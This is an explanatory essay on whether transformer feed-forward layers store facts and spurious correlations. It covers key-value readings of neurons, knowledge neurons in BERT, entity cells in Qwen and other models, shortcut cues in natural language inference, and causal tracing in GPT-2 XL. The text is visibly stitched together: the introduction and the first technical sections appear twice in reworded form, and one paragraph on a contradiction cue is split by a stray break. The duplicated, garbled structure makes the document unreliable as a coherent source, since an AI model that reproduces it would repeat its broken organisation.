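# Where factual knowledge and spurious correlations are stored in transformer feed-forward layers

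## Feed-forward layers, facts and spurious correlations

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Each layer in the stack contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Many papers call the feed-forward layer the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. Feed-forward layers hold most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many researchers think they also store facts such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin".

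Language models learn spurious correlations as well as facts from their training text. If reviews that name a certain actor tend to be favourable, a model learns to associate the name with high ratings, even though the name is not evidence that the next film is good. Models learn stereotypes in the same way. Next-token training does not distinguish these patterns from facts, because learning either reduces prediction error. Whether the two are stored in the same neurons and layers matters to anyone who wants to remove a stereotype without altering the facts.

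### Inside a transformer layer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that later work on their internals has largely adopted. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every attention and feed-forward layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

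Because everything is added together, the score for "Dublin" is a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the input token. This decomposition is why localisation might work. Localisation is the search for the neurons, layers or token positions on which a given behaviour depends.

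An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In "The capital of Ireland is", a head at the last word can bring over information from the position of "Ireland". The feed-forward layer at the last word can use information from that position only if attention heads have brought it over.

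The plain feed-forward layer computes

FFN(x) = W_out · f(W_in · x)

where x is the residual stream vector at one position (after a rescaling step that I leave out of the formula) and f is a simple function applied to each number separately.

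## Feed-forward layers, facts and spurious correlations

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The text is processed by a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention layer, which carries information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Many papers call the feed-forward layer the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Feed-forward layers hold most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many researchers think they are also where the model stores facts such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin".

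Language models learn spurious correlations from their training text as well as facts. If reviews that name a certain actor tend to be favourable, the model learns to associate the name with a high rating, even though the name does not indicate whether the next film is good. Models learn stereotypes in the same way. Next-token training does not distinguish these patterns from facts, because learning either one lowers the model's prediction error. Whether the two are stored in the same neurons and layers matters to anyone who wants to remove a stereotype without altering the facts.

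### Inside a transformer layer

Later work on the internals of transformers has largely adopted the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every attention and feed-forward layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. What a layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

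Because every contribution is added, the score for "Dublin" is a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the input token. Localisation, the search for the neurons, layers or token positions on which a behaviour depends, has a chance of working because the score separates into these terms.

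An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, transforms it, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In "The capital of Ireland is", a head can move information from "Ireland" to "is". The feed-forward layer at "is" receives information from "Ireland" only through the attention heads.

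The plain feed-forward layer computes

FFN(x) = W_out · f(W_in · x)

Here x is the residual stream vector at one position, after rescaling, and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each output of f is the activation of one neuron. Elhage and colleagues give four neurons per residual stream dimension as typical. At that ratio, a standard layer with d dimensions has 8d² weights in its two feed-forward matrices and 4d² in its attention matrices.

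The same product, written neuron by neuron, is

FFN(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + f(k₃·x) v₃ + …

where kᵢ is a row of W_in and vᵢ a column of W_out. The dot product kᵢ·x measures how well the input matches the neuron's pattern, and the result sets how much of the fixed vector vᵢ goes into the residual stream. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, call k the key and v the value, following work from 2021 that likened the layer to a memory with lookup keys. Much of the talk of "storage" goes back to that comparison.

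The formula also gives a reason to study single neurons. Because f acts on each number separately, the neurons are special directions, and this makes them more likely to be meaningful on their own, as Ferrando and colleagues note. They also report that most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated inputs. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model may store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern over many of them.

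### The gated layer, with one neuron worked by hand

Recent models mostly use a different feed-forward layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several versions in which two projections of the input multiply each other. The version called SwiGLU went into PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). It computes

FFN(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ W_up · x)

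The sign ⊙ means multiplication number by number, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, g for the gate and u for the up projection, and the layer's output is again a sum of neuron vectors:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) vᵢ

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, with x = (1, 2), and a neuron has gate weights (1, 0.5) and up weights (1, 1). The gate input is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and SiLU(2) is about 1.76. The up projection gives 1 + 2 = 3. The activation is about 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, so the neuron adds 5.28 times its output vector to the stream.

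If the up weights are instead (1, −1), the gate value stays the same, but the up projection gives 1 − 2 = −1 and the activation becomes about −1.76, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. If that vector points towards "Dublin", the neuron raises the score of "Dublin" with the original up weights and lowers it with the new ones. A plain ReLU neuron cannot subtract its output vector, because its activation is never negative.

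Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out another way the sign can be reversed. SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a gate input of −1 gives about −0.27, and multiplying that by an up projection of 3 gives an activation of about −0.81. Understanding what a gated neuron does therefore requires knowing the context as well as the output vector.

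Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Yi families. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to add more of the direction they detect, while those in later layers tended to remove it. Based on the geometry of the weights, the researchers hypothesize that the early neurons help to build up information about a subject before the model recalls a fact about it.

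### Facts, spurious correlations and shortcuts

Experiments need facts in a uniform format, so researchers usually write each one as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They then turn the triple into a prompt that leaves out the object and check whether the model supplies it. Because the triple doesn't specify any wording, researchers have to choose the wording of each prompt.

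A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper connection to it and fails elsewhere. A shortcut is a model's use of such a pattern. A model doesn't necessarily use every spurious correlation in its training data, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a procedure for distinguishing correlations that are merely present in the data from those the model uses.

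Their main example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the training set MNLI, sentence pairs that share more than two words are more likely to be entailments. This cue is present in 88.5% of entailment pairs, but it is weak, because only 39% of the pairs that have it are entailments, compared with the third expected by chance in a balanced sample. The cue also has nothing to do with entailment itself. "The lawyer called the doctor" and "The doctor called the lawyer" share every word, but neither entails the other.

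To find out whether models use the cue, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove the overlap but keep the logical relation. The predicted probability of entailment fell by 15.0 percentage points on average. Both models they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, depended on the cue in all three training runs. They chose these small models from 2018 and 2019 because earlier work had already established their shortcuts. The 15 points are an upper bound on this cue's effect, since the rewriting also removed other cues that occurred with it. In a check of 100 rewritten pairs, 94 had kept their correct label.

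A model does not necessarily use a correlated cue as a shortcut. RoBERTa, for example, ignored three contradiction cues that BERT used. A fourth cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had the strongest correlation, with an odds ratio of 10, but failed the test on both models. I would not rely on this last case.

 

The cue's rarity may have contributed to the failure, since it occurs in only 1.0% of contradiction pairs. Its average drop of 7.4 points was larger than the drops for two of the cues that passed on BERT alone (6.8 and 6.7 points), though smaller than for any cue that passed on both models.

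Unlike a fact, word overlap is a relation between words at different positions, so a feed-forward layer can respond to it only after attention heads have brought the words together. An actor's name that predicts a rating is much more like "Ireland", because each is a single subject associated with an attribute.

### What "stored here" can mean

Saying that a neuron or layer stores a fact can mean that the fact can be read from it, that changing its activity changes the model's answer, that training encoded the fact in its weights, or that editing those weights changes the fact wherever it comes up. Evidence for one of these often doesn't show whether the others are true.

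The weakest claim is that information can be read from a model's internal vectors. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced one tool for reading it, the logit lens. The lens multiplies the residual stream vector at a middle layer by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector, and shows which words score highest. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense, the middle layers a fair guess and the later layers a refinement of it. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at an earlier layer and the correct "oregressive" at a later one.

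Failing to find interpretable information in a layer is weak evidence that the layer contains none. On one passage, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the trained variant in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) produced interpretable output earlier. Successful readings also have limits. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a highly accurate probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property in a model's activations, does not show that the model uses the information.

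That requires intervening on the model. Ablation sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures what the model loses. Setting it to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later components also sometimes compensate for the loss. Ablating the gated neuron above while its activation is −1.76 removes a subtraction from the score of "Dublin" and so raises it.

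Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". If copying a feed-forward output from the Paris run into the Rome run flips the answer from "Italy" to "France", that output carried the information that determined the country. Causal tracing, the basis of the best-known claims about layers, is a version of activation patching. Naganna and colleagues used patching to study arithmetic in Llama-3 models. They chose problems that a model solved in one format, such as Python code, but failed in another, such as a word problem, and copied the activations of a shared set of neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures.

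A component can pass such a test without storing anything itself, because it may only relay what earlier layers computed. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, make this objection to activation patching and swap weights instead. They finetuned four models on invented films with real actors, then put the finetuned weights into each original model only at chosen token positions. Using these weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. At the last token, feed-forward layers near the end of the model contributed to the recall.

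*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test by moving either activations or weights from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base version. Activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in shallow layers, and the two lists overlapped little. The paper studied instruction following, so these layers may not hold for facts, but the two tests could also disagree about where facts are stored. Both weight methods also need a second model that lacks the knowledge in question, which is easy to get for finetuned facts and much harder for facts from pretraining.

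Editability is the hardest requirement to meet, because a fact comes up in many forms. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that a model needs to recall one fact in one question format, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a true-or-false statement. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablating such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. An edit aimed at one format may therefore leave the model's answers in other formats unchanged.

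That last step is an inference, since the experiment removed components and did not rewrite a fact. The search also rewarded sets that left other formats unaffected, so it shows that format-specific parts exist but does not rule out a shared part. However, Elhelo and colleagues found a similar split during training. In OLMo-3-7B, 47.9% of the fact-and-format pairs they could test had not appeared by the point when a single shared store would have made them available. Arithmetic, which has shared neurons, seems to work differently.

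### Three views of where facts sit

One view is that single neurons store facts. The classic example is the knowledge neuron, a feed-forward neuron that an attribution method ranks as important for one fact across several phrasings. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) revives the idea with neurons for individual people and things. Suppressing these neurons impairs recall about the entity, and activating just one often restores it. A second view is that many neurons in certain layers store facts jointly. A third is that facts have no specific location, and that feed-forward layers contain word patterns from which the rest of the model assembles an answer. How to separate facts from spurious correlations depends on the view. If single neurons store facts, one can list the neurons behind a fact and those behind a stereotype, compare the lists, and hope to delete one without the other.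 If facts are stored across a layer, a fact and a stereotype can share that layer but use different neurons, so finding both in layer 17 does little to show whether they can be separated. If the layers contain only word patterns, the link from "Ireland" to "Dublin" and the link from an actor's name to a high rating may be the same kind of thing, and searching by location would not distinguish the true one from the spurious one.

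## The case that single neurons hold facts

Defenders of the single-neuron view hold that a handful of neurons, and sometimes just one, control whether a model can recall a particular fact, or anything at all about a particular person or place. This is a weaker claim than the simplest version of the idea, in which each fact has its own neuron. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so a single neuron could become active on text about the capital of Ireland and add a vector pointing towards "Dublin". If every fact were stored this way, a researcher could find the neuron for each fact and change that fact alone.

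### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, introduced the terms used for this view, calling a neuron's input weights its key and its output vector its value. They built on an earlier observation that a feed-forward layer has almost the same formula as a neural memory, an older design. The difference is that a neural memory turns the matches between its input and the keys into weights that add up to one, while a feed-forward layer's weights need not. Because the formula does not show what the keys and values contain, Geva and colleagues had people examine them.

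Their model was trained on Wikipedia text and had 16 layers, each with 4,096 plain ReLU neurons. They picked ten neurons per layer at random, 160 in all, and computed each neuron's activation on every beginning of every training sentence: "I", then "I love", then "I love dogs". Graduate students in natural language processing read the 25 beginnings that activated each neuron most. A pattern counted if at least three of the 25 shared it. The students marked a pattern as shallow if the same words recurred and as semantic if the same topic recurred.

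They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, the patterns covered roughly 65% to 80% of the beginnings. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where one neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns, such as text about television shows or text that breaks off in the middle of a time range, were more common in layers 10 to 16. This fits the result of a larger test on 1,600 neurons, in which deleting the last word of a beginning changed the activation less in the upper layers, so those neurons depended less on the exact final word.

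Geva and colleagues in effect applied the logit lens to weights to read the values. They checked whether each output vector's top-ranked word matched the word that followed, in the training text, the beginning that activated the neuron most strongly. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. One neuron in layer 15 had "each" as its top word, and "each" was the next word in 68% of the 50 beginnings that activated the neuron most strongly, including one about bees and wasps that resemble each other.

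"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" showed that neurons have triggers people can recognise, and that some upper-layer neurons promote a fitting next word. It showed little about facts, because the published examples are phrases and topics, and the researchers did not test what the model would lose if something inside it were changed. The measurements are also evidence against a strict view that a single neuron holds a fact. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. When a neuron and its layer agreed, the word was a common one such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store only very frequent patterns whole.

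Judging a neuron by its 25 strongest inputs can also be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how easy neurons are to interpret in Gemma 3 4B, a much newer model with gated layers. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using few active features at a time. Across the whole range of activations, the neurons were noticeably harder to interpret. A neuron that looks like a "television shows" neuron at its highest activations may respond to several other things at ordinary levels. Still, the key-value reading has held up fairly well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

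### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts rather than patterns. They used BERT-base, a 2018 model with 12 layers and 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each layer. BERT fills in a blank using the words on both sides, rather than continuing a text.

Dai and colleagues wrote each fact triple as a fill-in-the-blank (cloze) prompt, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They took 27,738 facts covering 34 relations from an existing dataset, with an average of between eight and nine wordings per relation. Each answer had to be a single word.

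For each prompt they scored every feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank, using a method called integrated gradients:

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's activation in a normal run, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is held at a fraction α of that value. The derivative is the rate at which this probability changes with the activation. The integral averages that rate from zero to the normal activation, and multiplying by w̄ gives the total change in probability. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by adding up the rate at 20 evenly spaced points.

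Suppose a neuron's normal activation is 2, and the slope is measured at four points instead of 20. If the slopes at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.2 and the score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. This means the neuron accounts for about 40 percentage points of the answer's probability. The method averages over the whole path because using only the slope at the normal activation would give this neuron a score of zero.

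Since the formula varies only one neuron, the exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much ablating that neuron would lower the answer's probability. A high score therefore shows that the answer depends on the neuron, though the neuron may only relay the fact rather than store it.

A neuron then had to pass two thresholds to count as a knowledge neuron. Its score had to exceed a fifth of the highest score in a prompt, and it had to do so in a large enough share of the prompts expressing the same fact in different words. The second threshold was meant to filter out neurons tied to grammar or to one particular word, because only neurons tied to the fact should keep scoring highly when the wording changes.

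Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. Their procedure largely determined this number, although people often cite it as a discovery about BERT. They started the required share of prompts at 70% and adjusted it in steps of five points until the average lay between two and five neurons.

The procedure left open how many neurons different facts would share. On average, two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons, and two facts with the same relation shared 1.23. When Dai and colleagues instead picked the most active neurons, the overlaps were 1.92 and 2.85, so their method finds something more specific than general activity. But an overlap of 1.23 out of about four neurons per fact suggests that some of them have to do with the relation "capital of" rather than with Ireland.

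BERT-base also has too few feed-forward neurons for every fact to have its own set. At 4.13 neurons each, 27,738 facts would need about 114,600 neurons, and the model has 36,864. The average neuron would therefore have to serve about three facts from this dataset alone. Superposition is one account of how that could work.

Most knowledge neurons were in the topmost layers. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the paper lists one neuron in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to the most active neurons had almost no effect, lowering the probability by 1.47% when they were set to zero and by 1.27% when they were doubled. These changes are relative, so a 29% fall takes an answer from a probability of 0.50 to about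 0.35, which often leaves it in first place. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero is also a weaker test than it looks, because the method had selected them for having this effect.

A test on web text is more convincing because it used sentences that were not used to select the neurons. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the Bing search engine and hid a word in each. The average activation of a fact's knowledge neurons was 0.485 on sentences containing both subject and object, 0.019 on sentences containing only the subject, and −0.018 on random ones. Even among sentences that name both Ireland and Dublin, activation was higher on those that state the relation. It was 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin Ireland's capital and largest city, and −0.30 on one recommending a visit.

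Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by changing the output vectors of about four neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding a multiple of the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed randomly chosen neurons. They presented this as a proof of concept and noted that they had not studied how knowledge neurons interact, or whether a model uses the same neurons when a fact is expressed less directly than in a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

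### Single neurons in later models

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) studied that last question in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Its test questions combine two facts, as in "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" The researchers used simple questions to find the knowledge neurons for each fact, then changed those neurons while the model answered the combined question.

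In LLaMA3-8B, setting the neurons for both facts to zero made 91.61% of correct answers wrong, while zeroing the same number of random neurons made 3.65% wrong. Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 38.05% of wrong answers, compared with 0.88% for random neurons. The difference was smaller in LLaMA2-7B, where zeroing random neurons made a quarter of the correct answers wrong.

So at least some knowledge neurons matter outside the prompts that identified them. But random neurons are a weak control, because a neuron with a large influence on one answer may influence many. The knowledge neurons of an unrelated fact would be a stronger one. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) supports this concern. It applied the method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found largely the same neurons for nearly every fact, which Balogh takes as a sign that they route information rather than store it.

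Researchers have criticized the attribution method too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that integrated gradients is noisy on deep models and slow to compute. They instead used a method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and needs only one backward pass. With it, they found that about 200 neurons almost fully account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Sparse autoencoder features did no better, although many researchers had adopted them because they believed neurons were too muddled to use.

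Arora and colleagues also tested factual recall with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". That is a strong effect for one neuron out of several hundred thousand. But the neuron plays the same part for other states, so it isn't specific to the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. In the Dallas example, a separate pair of neurons represented Texas, and suppressing that pair made the model name the capitals of other states. The model seems to produce the fact by combining neurons for the state with neurons for the relation.

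### Entity cells

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, which looks for neurons that represent entities, makes the best current case that single neurons hold facts. Its title alludes to the grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person. Mor Geva, the first author of the key-value paper, is one of its four authors.

Dai and colleagues kept the fact constant and varied the wording. The entity-cell study keeps the entity constant and varies what the prompt asks about it: "The origin of Donald Trump", "The role of Donald Trump" and so on. The researchers recorded every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation using the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 unrelated prompts, which gives a value z, and then computed a stability score:

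S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score is high for a neuron that is strongly active whenever a prompt mentions the entity, whatever the question. If a neuron has z values of 8 and 10 on two prompts, the mean is 9, the standard deviation is 1 and the score is 81. A neuron with values of 3 and 15 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 6, so its score is only 13.5. The neuron with the highest score in the model becomes the candidate entity cell.

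The researchers did this for 200 popular entities (48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films) in seven models. Most of their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The search covered every layer, and 99% of the top cells in that model were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the cells for "Power" and "Saw", which are also everyday English words.

One test of whether recall depends on a cell is to multiply the cell's activation by a factor that is lowered step by step from 1 to −3. Setting the factor to −3 for the Obama cell reduced recall of facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In tests of this kind, 131 of the 200 cells substantially affected recall about their own entity without disrupting the model in general.

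A factor of −3, however, makes the neuron subtract three times what it normally adds, rather than just removing its contribution. That could push the model away from Obama even if other neurons would have made up for a plain ablation. The test shows that the neuron strongly and specifically influences recall, but it is weaker evidence that recall depends on the neuron in normal use.

The 69 cells that failed are not clear evidence against the view either, because neurons can be redundant. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, but removing all six changed the predictions drastically. If an entity has such a group, a search for its single best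 neuron could easily miss the group.

The injection experiment did the reverse. The researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the position of X, they inserted the average internal vector of many entities, then set a single neuron to a value typical of Obama. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

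This experiment covered only the 131 neurons that had passed the suppression test, and the results are for the 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name. The model recovered 63.3% of those answers with the correct entity's neuron, but only 1.8% with either another entity's neuron or the average vector alone. Using several neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that succeeded only from 41 to 42, out of 79.

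This is the most impressive result for the single-neuron view. The prompt contains nothing about Obama, yet changing one number inside the model is enough to recover who he is. The control with the wrong neuron makes it unlikely that a strong change to any neuron would have done the same. However, the researchers tried nine strengths per entity, the largest 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best one. They acknowledge that this makes the result optimistic and that a fixed strength would be a fairer test.

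Another experiment tested whether the cells respond to an entity or only to its name. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top cell, and the short and long forms of "FBI" also shared one. So did "Paris" written in several scripts, which matching letters cannot explain.

On the other hand, the full list of cells has some odd pairs. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, while New York and New York City have different ones. Because the method uses activations at the last token of a name, it may sometimes pick a neuron for the word "Madrid", or for something the city and the club have in common. Both Madrid entries passed the suppression test, so at least that neuron is not specific to one entity.

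The results were much weaker in other models. The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed a common injection test that allowed up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
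| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, so ordinary further training leaves the cells mostly in place. Qwen3-8B also had early cells, but their effects were less clear. In OLMo-7B, suppressing an entity's cell also harmed recall about the comparison entity. The top cells of the non-Qwen models were more spread out and lay deeper, so the concentration in the first six layers may be a feature of Qwen models. The researchers suggest that differences in training data could be the reason, but they did not test this.

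The paper lists further limits. All the entities come from one dataset and are popular, so the results provide little evidence about obscure people and places. The search used two prompts per entity, so the standard deviation in the score is a rough estimate. Most measurements use only the first token of the answer, and the questions cover few relations.

Other recent work makes the cells' location in the first few layers surprising. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, and that in late layers such features account for more than half of all feature activity. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, the share was close to zero. They suggest this may be because early neurons respond to more unrelated things. If so, we would expect few of them to be devoted to one entity. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by running both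 methods on the same layers of the same model.

Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts without specifying any behaviours in advance. Small groups of neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. Most groups dealt with set phrases, formatting, grammar or the suppression of particular words. Only 3.7% fell under retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic. But the search could have missed entity cells entirely, because it examined only the last token of each prompt and these cells act at the name, which usually comes earlier.

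### A neuron for one fact and a neuron for an entity

Knowledge neurons and entity cells both support the claim that single neurons matter, but they would have different functions. In "The capital of Ireland is", an entity cell acts at "Ireland", in the early layers, whether the question concerns the capital, the currency or the population. A knowledge neuron acts in the late layers, at the position where the answer has to appear, and should be active only when the text is about the capital. Removing the knowledge neuron should stop the model from producing "Dublin", while removing the entity cell should stop it from recalling any fact about Ireland.

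An entity cell therefore need not contain any facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* compares the cells to a vocabulary of entities that gives access to facts held in circuits elsewhere. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) supports this view. In a Llama model and a Qwen model, several layers had to process the entity's tokens before its attributes became available, and in more than 80% of cases a different set of layers could do the same processing.

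The difference matters when changing a single fact, because turning the Obama cell up or down affects the model's recall of his spouse, birthplace and party together. When the entity-cell researchers tried to change only the spouse, they had to compute a new vector to add at that layer, with a penalty for disturbing six other facts about him. They tested this method only on Obama's spouse.

Likewise, if a spurious link between an actor's name and a high film rating depends on the actor's entity cell, suppressing the cell would remove both the bias and the model's knowledge of the actor's films. Removing only the bias would require something like a knowledge neuron for that one link. Dai and colleagues looked for such neurons only for facts, and even in BERT, two facts with the same relation shared on average more than one of their roughly four neurons.

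## The case that certain layers hold facts

A fact could be stored in a particular group of layers even if it doesn't have its own neuron. On this view, a band of neighbouring feed-forward layers retrieves information about a subject at the last token of the subject's name. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", this happens at the end of "Needle", several tokens before the model has to produce "Seattle". The lookup involves thousands of neurons, which need not be individually interpretable.

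Researchers built this case in 2022 and 2023 on models such as GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are very small by current standards. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same general pattern in newer models, but they also cast doubt on the idea that each fact is stored in one fixed band of layers.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the internal vectors on which a factual answer depends. They took GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 prompts that it completed correctly, and compared three kinds of run:

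- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual, and the researchers save the residual stream vector at every layer and token position.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors with which the subject's tokens enter the model. The model can then no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the average probability of the right answer falls from 27.0% to 8.5%.
- In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back a single saved vector, at one layer and one position, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

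The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.40 in the restored run, the noise lowered the probability by 0.50 and the restored vector has an indirect effect of 0.30.

Two sites had large indirect effects on average. One, the late site, was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which is expected because the answer has to be there by the end. The other, the early site, was the last token of the subject. Restoring the vector there at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

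A residual stream vector contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result alone does not single out feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues therefore restored feed-forward outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, with the peak in the window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs had an effect of up to 1.6 points. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs had the larger effect.

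The ten-layer window covers a fifth of the model, and the researchers needed it because the decisive information seems to build up over several layers. So causal tracing did not show that a particular layer holds a particular fact.

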